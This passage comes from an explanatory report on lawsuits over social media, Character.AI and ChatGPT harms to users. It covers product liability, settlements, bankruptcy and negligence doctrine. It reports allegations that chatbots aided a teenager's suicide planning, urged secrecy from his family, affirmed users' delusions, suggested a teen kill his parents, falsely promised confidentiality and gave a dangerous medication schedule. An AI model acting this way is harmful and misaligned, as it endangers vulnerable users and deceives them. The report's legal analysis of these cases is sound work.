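School districts are trying to recover a cost that no single student bears. They say that the platforms fostered compulsive use, that students' health deteriorated, and that schools had to spend money on the consequences. Rogers sets out this theory in her *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order* (2026), which concerns Breathitt County in Kentucky. (MDL stands for multidistrict litigation, in which one federal judge prepares many similar cases for trial.)

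The average effect of social media matters far more to a school district's case than it did to K.G.M.'s. Suppose 18% of a district's 10,000 students would have needed counseling anyway, and social media raised the figure to 20%. The district pays to counsel 200 extra students. Nobody can tell which 200, so most of them would struggle to win their own suits, like the rejected borrowers at Wells Fargo. The district doesn't need to identify them, because it paid to counsel all 2,000. But it does need good evidence that the figure would have been 18% without social media, which is what the scientists dispute.

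Districts face a legal obstacle too. Courts often reject claims for losses that a plaintiff suffers only because someone else was hurt. Kuhl dismissed the districts' claims in state court in Los Angeles on that ground in June 2024, though she was more favorable to individual plaintiffs than Rogers was. Rogers let many of the districts' federal claims go ahead in Oakland that October. The first district chosen for trial settled with all of the companies, so there is no verdict on the districts' theory.

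### What New Mexico could ask for

The same week as the K.G.M. verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a suit by the state's attorney general. The state had accused Meta of knowingly harming children's mental health and concealing what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. State investigators had posed as children online and recorded the sexual solicitations they received.

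New Mexico's $375 million award was 125 times K.G.M.'s compensation, mainly because the jury counted violations of the state's consumer protection law. K.G.M. had to prove that Meta had injured her, and her compensation depended on how badly. New Mexico could seek a penalty for each violation without proving that any particular child had become ill. The law allows up to $5,000 per violation, so the award implies at least 75,000 violations.

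The state also asked a judge for money to repair the damage and for changes to the product. In August, the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). The order also limits users under 18 to 90 hours a month, restricts AI chatbots and requires warnings on the platforms. K.G.M. won money, but her verdict did not require either company to change anything.

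Penalties charged per violation can also grow out of proportion to any measured harm. In October, a New Mexico judge in a separate case ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over misleading statements about privacy and hate speech on Facebook. Meta said it would appeal.

### Which design changes came from the lawsuits?

The largest changes came from another public suit. On August 26, 2026, in the second week of a trial before Rogers, Meta settled with nearly every state. It will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and $5 billion more if other large platforms adopt comparable protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Rogers approved the deal with the 29 states in her court the same day, as Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports. Florida did not join the settlement, nor did New Mexico, which had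 already won its case.

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the new rules for users under 18. Meta must limit these users to two hours a day and lock them out from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent agrees otherwise. It must also hide like counts, ban cosmetic surgery filters and offer a feed without personalized recommendations. An independent auditor will check compliance and can report concerns to the attorneys general.

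Companies had made smaller changes earlier, and their timing gives some idea of the reasons:

| Date | Change | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | YouTube turns autoplay off by default for users aged 13 to 17 | Law: Britain's design code for children took full effect weeks later |
| December 2021 | Instagram offers reminders to take a break | Publicity: a whistleblower had just released Meta's internal research, and Instagram's chief was about to testify in the Senate |
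| September 2024 | Instagram makes teenagers' accounts private by default and mutes notifications at night | Mixed: the states had sued, Congress was debating a bill, and California's governor signed a law on addictive feeds three days later |
| August 2026 | Meta agrees to time limits, hidden like counts and an auditor | Lawsuits by the states |

The first two changes came before the wave of addiction suits, so those suits did not cause them. Nobody outside Meta can say how much each pressure contributed to the 2024 accounts. The link to litigation is clearest for the 2026 settlement, which Meta agreed to in the middle of a trial. The K.G.M. verdict five months earlier may have made Meta more willing to settle, because it showed that jurors would accept the design theory, but the states had been suing under their own laws since 2023.

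In the settlement, Meta also agreed to hide like counts, which neither a legislature nor a court could have forced it to do. California's 2024 law would have hidden like counts from minors, but a federal appeals court held in September 2025 that this part of the law violated the First Amendment. Rogers had ruled that Section 230 kept the states from challenging the display of likes at all.

The terms bind only Meta, though, and a teenager who reaches the two-hour limit on Instagram can open TikTok. The states tried to account for this with a provision that lowers Meta's daily limit to one hour and sets the nighttime block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. if other platforms agree to similar terms.

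## Companion chatbots: Character.AI from first lawsuit to bankruptcy

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was a federal suit in Florida over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had become attached to a chatbot. It was the first of several suits by families over deaths and injuries they linked to Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google, which had licensed the company's technology, agreed to settle before any trial. In October, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy, so anyone with an unpaid claim against it now has to compete with its other creditors.

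Harm from a companion chatbot is easier to trace than harm from Instagram because the chatbot leaves a transcript. A family can read what the software wrote to their child and when, while teenagers who sue Instagram have to show what years of scrolling did to them. The transcript doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the harm, because a teenager who is already depressed may be more likely to confide in one.

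### Megan Garcia's suit

Sewell Setzer III, who lived in Orlando, started using Character.AI in the spring of 2023. He spent months in conversation, some of it sexual, with a chatbot modeled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October for wrongful death, negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices.

Garcia also sued Google and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. The founders had worked on Google's conversational model LaMDA and left in 2021 after Google refused to release a chatbot they had built, according to the families' lawyers. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google rehired them and licensed some of Character.AI's technology in a $2.7 billion deal, as Nolan reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026).

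### The May 2025 ruling: product and speech

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing in part that Character.AI is a service, not a product, which would have defeated the product liability claims. Courts have generally refused to treat the ideas in a book, film or game as a product, even when somebody acts on them. Conway held that the app was a product insofar as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app itself rather than from ideas or expression within it. Garcia had alleged several such defects, including the failure to confirm users' ages and the lack of a way to exclude indecent content.

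This distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a car. Character.AI accepted American users from the age of 13, so an age check would have helped Sewell only if the company had also given minors a safer version. Garcia's broader complaint was that the characters seemed human and encouraged Sewell to depend on them. A designer can choose to make a chatbot behave this way, but users experience that behavior only through the words it produces.

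The defendants also argued that the First Amendment gives users a right to receive what a chatbot writes. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. In her view, the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are expression. They could have raised the defense again with more evidence.

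In *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, Calvert (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. If courts agree, he expects most tort claims to fail unless the plaintiff can meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement. Claims over a missing age check would have a better chance of surviving than claims over what a character wrote.

Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the others proceed. Google and the founders remained defendants. Garcia had alleged that Google supplied a component of the product and helped the company while knowing of the danger, and Conway found both theories plausible enough to continue. She set a trial for November 2026.

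### Families in Texas, Colorado and New York

Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024. One alleged that a chatbot had encouraged their 17-year-old son to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents would be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. The other said the app had exposed their young daughter to sexual conversations.

In September 2025, families in Colorado and New York filed more suits. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, had died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Sewell. Her parents sued almost a year after Garcia did. The New York case concerned a girl who attempted suicide after her mother cut off her access to the app, and survived.

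That same month, one of the Texas mothers told a Senate committee that the company had tried to force her into arbitration under terms her son had accepted as a minor. Arbitration would have kept the dispute away from a jury and largely out of public view.

### From warnings to a ban on minors

When Garcia sued in October 2024, Character.AI announced a notice after an hour of use and a pop-up that directed users who wrote about self-harm to a suicide prevention line. In December, days after the Texas suit, it described a separate model for teenagers with stricter limits on romantic content. In March 2025, it began offering parents a weekly email about their child's activity.

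On October 29, 2025, the company announced its largest change, a ban on open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18. It gave itself until November 25 to finish, and added a system to estimate users' ages. Lawyers for the families told Nolan they worried about how the company would enforce the ban and how a sudden cutoff would affect children who had become dependent on the chatbots.

The timing of the 2024 changes suggests that the lawsuits prompted them, although the company said it had already been working on some of the changes. Garcia's suit also became national news as soon as she filed it, so nobody can tell how much the company was responding to the fear of damages and how much to the bad press.

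Regulators probably had more to do with the ban. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. California's governor signed a law on them in October, and the day before Character.AI announced the ban, two senators introduced a bill to keep minors off such products. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, but it had little reason to credit the people suing it, and the families had given both reporters and regulators much of their material. Most likely, the suits started the pressure, and the prospect of regulation made it strong enough for the company to give up a whole group of customers.

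### A settlement without terms

In January 2026, court filings showed that Google, Character.AI and the founders had reached a "settlement in principle" with the families. The filings included no terms and no admission of liability. Garcia's case therefore never reached the November trial.

The families had good reasons to accept. They avoided years of litigation and a public trial about their children's most private conversations. But later plaintiffs lost several things they could have used:

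- **A price.** The K.G.M. verdict gave lawyers at least one figure for what a social media case may be worth. Lawyers deciding whether to take a chatbot case have no such figure from Character.AI.
- **Evidence.** A trial would have shown what the company and Google knew about the risks to children. Without one, another family has to ask for the same documents again.
- **An answer on causation.** No jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death.
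- **An appeal.** Conway's ruling does not bind other judges, and no higher court reviewed her reasoning on products or speech.

Families suing OpenAI over ChatGPT can still cite the judge's order, and Garcia's complaint remains public. But the complaint contains only one side's allegations. Internal documents and testimony would have let outsiders test them.

The settlement also affected what the lawyers were willing to say in public. Calvert quotes a joint statement by Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented the plaintiffs, praising the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teen safety. The praise may be sincere, but outsiders can't check whether the settlement required those steps or whether the families could enforce them.

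### Did the lawsuits bankrupt the company?

Character Technologies, the company behind the app, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In another filing, it also blamed "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

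Character.AI was losing money even without its legal bills. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures that the news site 404 Media took from a declaration by the chief executive. From January through August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, a total of $75.8 million. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it took in at most $42.4 million over those eight months, at least $33.4 million less than it spent on computing and staff.

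The lawsuits may still have made a rescue harder. Many AI companies lose money and survive because investors keep funding them. Rijo reports in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (2026) that Character.AI's banker approached 28 potential buyers and received one offer, which was unusable. The banker said that litigation and regulatory problems had deterred bidders. The ban on minors presumably also reduced revenue.

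The available figures therefore do not show that the suits caused the insolvency. Heavy computing costs would have exhausted the company's money anyway without further funding, and the suits gave investors another reason not to provide it. The size of the January settlement might change this assessment, but the amount is confidential.

### What bankruptcy does to an injury claim

A bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, which halts almost all lawsuits against the bankrupt company. An injured person must instead file a claim in the bankruptcy by a deadline, and a judge can later allow a trial to decide how much the claim is worth. If Garcia had not settled, the stay would have stopped her case against Character Technologies weeks before the trial. The stay has an exception for governments, so state attorneys general can generally keep enforcing safety and consumer protection laws. However,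 they cannot collect money judgments outside the bankruptcy.

The company's money then goes to its creditors in roughly this order:

1. Secured lenders, from the property that backs their loans
2. Lawyers, bankers and others who carry out the bankruptcy
3. Workers with recent unpaid wages, tax authorities and a few other priority creditors
4. Unsecured creditors, including most suppliers and people with injury claims, in proportion to what the company owes them
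5. Shareholders

Suppose the company's assets bring in $45 million and the first three groups take $20 million. If unsecured claims total $100 million, each creditor in the fourth group gets 25 cents on the dollar, and a family with a $4 million claim receives $1 million. Unlike a child who downloads an app, a supplier that worries about this can demand payment in advance.

The sale itself can also cut off claims. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character Technologies said it had asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. Bankruptcy law allows this because buyers pay more for a business without its old liabilities, and the extra money goes to creditors. Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) reports that the contract the app's buyer signed in November called for a court order that the buyer has no liability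 for "any user interactions" that occurred before the sale closed.

Such an order is hardest on people who discover an injury late. A mother who finds her son's chats in 2027 may be unable to sue the app's new owner over conversations from 2025, and the old company may have nothing left to pay her. Some precedent favors her. In 2016, a federal appeals court in New York let people sue the new General Motors over faulty ignition switches, despite a similar order, because the old company had known of the defect and had not given them proper notice. That decision does not bind the court in Delaware.

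### The auction of users' chats

The app's records were among the assets for sale. In a test by two consumer groups, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist had promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, 2026).

In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data. The company's draft sale contract included none of them, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). On November 14, the company chose an opening bid of $10 million for the app and its data from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. Within about a week, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale. Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of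 Child Data* (2026) reports that they said the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The judge, Brendan Shannon, let the bid stand but made the company name the bidder's backer, an investment firm called Octave Advisors. Oregon's attorney general also secured an independent monitor to review the sale, according to Nguyen's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026).

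Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a bid of over $32 million, Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). About $24.7 million of that is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay another $20 million, mainly to license Character.AI's technology. The court still has to approve both deals and has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

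The company says that it is not selling data to a data broker, and that accounts of users under 18 will not go to the buyer. But it can exclude only the minors it can identify, so the account of a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 may still be transferred. Chats from the excluded accounts could be evidence for families who have not yet sued, and the company did not say in its announcement whether it would keep or delete them.

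The buyer also did not commit to any safety rules in the November contract, although the company says it will uphold existing standards. The contract would not stop the new owner from letting minors back into open-ended chats. California's 2025 law would still apply. It requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets people sue over injuries caused by violations.

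### Why Google's presence matters

It is unclear how much, if anything, the remaining claimants will receive. Some private suits were still pending in December, with no sign of a plan to pay the claimants. The families who settled in January may have received their money before the bankruptcy. If the company still owed them any of it in October, they would normally be unsecured creditors for its share of the settlement money.

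A claim against Google is worth far more than the same claim against Character Technologies, because Google can pay in full and the automatic stay ordinarily protects only the bankrupt company. The $2.7 billion Google paid in 2024 is unlikely to help the claimants, since much of it reportedly went to buy out Character.AI's shareholders.

Google may owe only part of the damages, however, because in Florida, as in the Tesla case, a defendant generally pays only for its own share of the fault. If a jury set damages at $10 million and assigned 20% of the fault to Google, the family could collect $2 million from Google. At 25 cents on the dollar, the bankruptcy would pay another $2 million toward the remaining $8 million, for a total of $4 million.

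The family would first have to prove that Google was at fault. Google has said that it was a separate company from Character.AI and had no role in designing or managing the app.

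## ChatGPT: suits over suicide, delusion, killing and medical advice

Character.AI offered conversation with invented characters, while people use ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, for homework, company, medical questions and much else. The lawsuits against OpenAI are nearly as varied. Since August 2025, users and families have blamed ChatGPT for suicides, delusions, a killing and dangerous medical advice. By early December 2026, there was no sign of a verdict in any of these cases, so no jury has tested the plaintiffs' accounts of what ChatGPT did.

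### The Raine family's complaint

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. Their 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide on April 11. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and by the end of the year was confiding in it about anxiety and thoughts of suicide.

They allege that over the following months ChatGPT gave him information about methods, offered to draft a suicide note and discouraged him from letting his family see what he was planning. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find the evidence and stop him, it allegedly replied, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

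The Raines blame the design of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, which remembered personal details by default, imitated empathy and tended to agree with the user. They also allege that OpenAI had a stronger precaution that it didn't use for suicide. ChatGPT refused outright to reproduce copyrighted books, but OpenAI's written rules told it only to "take extra care" with suicide. The rules also allegedly conflicted, telling ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm but also to "assume best intentions" and not ask users what they meant.

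The complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI was explaining an update that it released two weeks after Adam died.

The family also claims that OpenAI cut safety testing short. Altman allegedly moved the launch of GPT-4o to May 13, 2024, a day before a Google event, leaving one week for evaluations that OpenAI had planned to spend months on. He allegedly overruled staff who wanted more time to look for dangerous behavior. The Raines sued before discovery, so they based these claims on press reports and public remarks by current and former employees.

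Even if the claims are true, the short schedule contributed to Adam's death only if more testing would have revealed the problem. The Raines' own complaint gives some reason to doubt that it would have. GPT-4o apparently got a perfect score on a test of how it handled requests for self-harm instructions, and another month of the same testing would probably have produced the same score. But each question was a single prompt, while Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. The Raines' argument that OpenAI ran the wrong kind of test is stronger, and they point out that it evaluated its next major model, GPT-5, on longer conversations.

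### OpenAI's answer

In its court response on November 25, 2025, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it (Carrier Management, 2025). MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, he also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life.

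His earlier suicidal thoughts do not give OpenAI a complete defense, because a defendant is generally liable for the harm it causes even if the injured person was already vulnerable. But those thoughts do matter to causation, since OpenAI would owe nothing if jurors concluded that he would have died anyway. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation, though they make exceptions.

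OpenAI also argues that Adam misused the product. Its terms require parental consent for users under 18 and prohibit them from using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its protections, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms*. These prohibitions may help the Raines as much as OpenAI, since a company would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee a misuse it had prohibited.

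OpenAI can also defend its testing as reasonable against the negligence claims, and the perfect score would be useful evidence. The Raines try to avoid that argument with strict product liability claims, which focus on the product. Those claims depend on whether California courts treat ChatGPT as a product, as the judge in Megan Garcia's case did with parts of Character.AI.

### A delusion, a killing and a drug schedule

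Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, sued OpenAI in November 2025. Over three weeks that spring, ChatGPT allegedly convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. He repeatedly asked it whether he was delusional, and it assured him he was not. He began to recover after describing the discovery to Google's chatbot, which told him it was almost certainly not real.

Unlike the Raines, Brooks faces the problem that emotional distress without a physical injury is often not enough for a negligence claim (Choi, 2024, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*). This may be less of a problem for a man with bipolar disorder who sued in July 2026, because he alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking until he attempted suicide (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*).

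*First County Bank v. OpenAI* concerns the death of Suzanne Adams, who was not talking to ChatGPT. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. The bank, as executor of her estate, sued in San Francisco that December. It alleges that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose", according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court about three weeks later, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his belief that his mother was spying on him. OpenAI tried unsuccessfully to stop the federal case.

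OpenAI can't argue that Adams misused ChatGPT or accepted its terms. But the bank has to overcome the general rule that nobody has a duty to stop one person from hurting another. Choi notes an exception for a defendant who actively increased the danger, as the bank alleges OpenAI did.

The most recent type of complaint concerns medical advice. On October 27, 2026, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death earlier that year. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering her off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive and was effectively practicing medicine without a license, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

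This case may be harder to judge than Adam Raine's. No responsible adviser would help a teenager plan a suicide, but a doctor might well write a tapering schedule. The dispute will therefore probably be over whether this schedule was wrong for this patient and whether ChatGPT should have offered one at all. Refusing could also do harm, because a patient determined to quit may stop abruptly, which is dangerous with epilepsy drugs. OpenAI will probably rely on its terms, which tell users not to treat answers as a substitute for professional advice.

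### One court for the California cases

Seven plaintiffs, including Brooks, sued OpenAI in California on November 6, 2025. On January 30, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the state cases to be coordinated, over the objection of one plaintiffs' lawyer. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12. Murphy paused the cases until a trial judge took over.

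The proceeding, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), is the state equivalent of the federal multidistrict litigation used for the social media cases. The plaintiffs can share discovery, so families do not have to fight separately for the same documents about GPT-4o, but each must still prove its own injury and what caused it.

In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits that it expects will join the proceeding. One is over the suicide of Mathias Habib, who was 15. His lawyers say he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If they can prove this, OpenAI will not be able to point to earlier risk factors, as it does against the Raines. The plaintiffs in the other two suits, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation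 by ChatGPT made them psychotic.

One woman obtained a court order within about a week of suing. She alleged that ChatGPT had fueled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. OpenAI had suspended his account, and on April 13, 2026, Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep it locked until a hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Courts can act this early when a plaintiff fears one identifiable person. The Raines want an order protecting minors and other vulnerable users, which is much harder to get before trial.

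### Why these cases reach court quickly

The Raines sued four and a half months after Adam died, while K.G.M. sued Meta and YouTube more than a decade after she began using their products. A sudden death makes a family look for an explanation, and Adam's parents found one when they searched his devices. They say that ChatGPT's role would otherwise have stayed hidden.

Lawyers can count messages in saved chats before discovery begins. The Raines say that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, with the weekly number rising from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 in April. They say OpenAI's systems recorded these flags at the time. But the family had no access to OpenAI's internal records, so their lawyers may have run the saved messages through OpenAI's publicly available moderation tool afterwards. If so, the figures show that OpenAI could have noticed the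 messages, but not whether it did.

Both sides can find support in the same transcript. The Raines count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, about six times as many as Adam made. OpenAI counts more than 100 referrals to help. Both counts can be accurate, since a message that urges someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. OpenAI says the family quoted selectively, and jurors would have to read long stretches of the conversations to decide whether it did.

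Outside experts can analyze transcripts too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran about 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks through software that marked more than 85% of them as showing unwavering agreement with the user. OpenAI had helped develop the software to measure such behavior, which suggests that the company had a tool that could have detected the pattern. The result doesn't prove that the agreement made Brooks delusional.

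The estate of Suzanne Adams is in a weaker position because the chats were in the account of her killer, Soelberg. He had posted videos of some of them online, and the bank alleges that OpenAI refused to provide the rest. Without those videos, her family might never have connected ChatGPT to her death.

### How many people never sue?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so those percentages come to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. By comparison, the coordinated proceeding began with 12 or 13 cases.

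The difference is enormous, but OpenAI's figures do not count people whom ChatGPT harmed. Many users were in distress before they opened the app. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that 3.7 million American adults made a suicide plan in 2023, so any product with 800 million users will reach many people in danger even if it has no effect on them. Some of the conversations OpenAI counted may have persuaded a person to get help. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are so rare that they are hard to detect and measure.

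To estimate the harm, we would also need to know how often ChatGPT responds badly to these users and how often a bad response causes serious harm. Nobody has published either number. If it responded badly to 1% of the 1.2 million, and one in a thousand of those people came to serious harm as a result, that would be 12 people a week, or about 600 a year. If either assumption is off by a factor of ten, the yearly total could be about 60 or 6,000.

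The figures also leave out some of the people who have sued. A patient who asks how to reduce her medication, or someone who delays going to a doctor, may show no sign of distress. A Florida pastor says he delayed on ChatGPT's advice until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Many injured people will never reach a lawyer because they deleted their chats or blame themselves, or because their families can't unlock the phone.

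### Proving that a developer was careless

A negligence claim is about what the company did, whereas a transcript shows what the model wrote. The replies to Adam were written by a model, not by anyone at OpenAI, and the model's behavior had developed in training on far more text than anyone could read. The plaintiff has to identify something a reasonable developer would have done differently, such as testing long conversations or sending repeated warning signs to a human reviewer.

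Choi explains that the ordinary standard compares a developer with a reasonably prudent one. A developer cannot excuse itself by pointing to common practice if the whole industry is careless, but it does not have to adopt research that is still new. Because AI developers disagree about good practice, he thinks the standard for doctors may suit them better. Doctors are liable only if they depart from an accepted custom of their profession. Using that standard would make the early cases harder for plaintiffs to win. If no major company tested long conversations about suicide in 2024, OpenAI could say that it had followed the custom.

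Plaintiffs also need experts who can explain all this to jurors. Yale law professor Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that there are few to choose from. Many people with the right knowledge used to work for the leading AI companies and may still own shares in them. Independent testers depend on those companies for access to their models.

Ramakrishnan would let some plaintiffs go to a jury without such evidence. Under his proposed malfunction doctrine, jurors could find a developer negligent if the plaintiff showed that its model behaved in a clearly flawed way. They could still find for the developer, and the plaintiff would still have to prove injury and causation. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it persuaded the jury that it had taken reasonable care.

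The idea extends an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a pedestrian, jurors may infer that somebody in the warehouse was careless, even though the pedestrian can't say who or how.

Ramakrishnan suggests that a court could define a malfunction as behavior that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or as behavior that violates a clear expectation of safety. A chatbot that urges a user to kill himself would meet either definition, and so would one that confirms a psychotic man's belief that his mother is plotting to murder him.

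In the epilepsy case, the alleged tapering schedule might count as a malfunction under the first definition, because practicing medicine without a license is a crime. But much of the sound medical advice that chatbots give might then count too. The second definition works better here, because courts could limit it to plainly unsafe advice.

The malfunction doctrine would not help Brooks if negligence law does not cover his kind of injury. For such cases, Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty to take care not to release models that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. He rejects a general duty to avoid causing emotional distress as too broad. Such a duty might make OpenAI liable for withdrawing an old model, because some users grieved when the company replaced GPT-4o in August 2025.

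### Would juries make chatbots less useful?

Critics of this approach think courts are bad at setting standards for new technology, because jurors hear about one death and not about the millions of people the same product helped. The R Street Institute's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* argues that vague duties push developers toward whatever is least likely to get them sued, and that precedents arrive after the technology has changed. The institute, a free-market think tank, also says that 70 to 80 cents of every dollar in tort costs goes to lawyers and overhead. It would rely more on industry standards and certification, but it accepts liability when defective systems cause tangible injuries. Its objection is therefore weaker against the Raines than against plaintiffs with less tangible losses.

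The policy analyst Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a system that would shield developers from some of these suits. The government would license private oversight bodies. A developer could choose to meet one body's heightened standard of care and would then be protected from tort liability when users misuse its models. In a case like Raine, the family and the company would probably dispute whether a suicidal teenager who confides in a chatbot is misusing it.

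Ramakrishnan shares the concern about useful products, but he sees it mainly as an argument against strict liability. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions about medicines. Each answer is worth $30 to society, the company earns $1 from it, and one of the million leads to a death with damages of $10 million. The answers do $20 million more good than harm. But under strict liability the company must pay for the death, so it earns $1 million, owes $10 million, and will stop answering. Under negligence, it can continue because it owes nothing if answering was reasonable and it took proper care, but then the dead person's family receives nothing.

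Judges can also dismiss weak negligence claims before trial if they think liability would do the public more harm than good. Ramakrishnan concedes that this is only a partial answer, since courts make mistakes and even a successful defense is expensive. The reply is most convincing for medical advice, where the benefits are large. The objection itself is weak against the conduct the Raines allege, because a chatbot that encourages suicide has no benefit. The main risk is that OpenAI would respond by making ChatGPT end every conversation about suicide, including those that help people.

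### What OpenAI changed, and when

OpenAI made some changes before the Raines sued. In late April 2025, it withdrew the overly supportive GPT-4o update after users complained, and in early August it added reminders to take a break.

On August 26, the day of the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A week later it promised parental controls, which it released on September 29. Parents can set hours when their children can't use ChatGPT, and OpenAI may alert parents if it detects signs of self-harm. In October, OpenAI announced that it had updated its main model to respond better to users in distress. It began estimating users' ages in January 2026 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February.

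Of these changes, the parental controls are most clearly connected to the suit. OpenAI promised them before the Federal Trade Commission opened its inquiry into companion chatbots and before Adam's father testified in the Senate. As with Character.AI's changes in 2024, though, bad press may have mattered more than fear of damages. The lawsuits probably mattered less to the removal of GPT-4o. OpenAI had first withdrawn it almost three weeks before the Raines sued, then restored it for paying customers after they protested.

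OpenAI could reverse any of these changes at any time, which is one reason the Raines still want a court order. The changes may also come up at trial. California does not let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. But its courts allow such evidence for strict product liability claims, so if ChatGPT counts as a product, jurors could hear about the parental controls, which were not available to Adam's parents.

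## Small harms to many people: TransUnion, Clearview and wrong voting information

The families who sued OpenAI had each suffered a loss serious enough for a lawyer to take the case. Software can instead do a little harm to each of a million people. The total harm may be far larger, but no victim has lost enough to justify a lawsuit, and some have lost nothing that a court recognizes.

A legislature can set a fixed payment for each violation, so that victims don't have to prove what they lost. Congress did this for credit reports and Illinois did it for scans of people's faces, with different results. Voters who get the wrong registration deadline from a chatbot can't claim a fixed payment.

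### TransUnion: false terrorist alerts

In 2011, a California car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because, in the salesperson's words, he was "on a terrorist list", according to *Grokking the Supreme Court's TransUnion Decision*, on Eric Goldman's blog. The dealer had seen an alert from TransUnion, a credit bureau. TransUnion compared consumers' names with a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people Americans may not do business with. It checked only first and last names, so if one Joe Smith was on the list, it flagged every Joe Smith.

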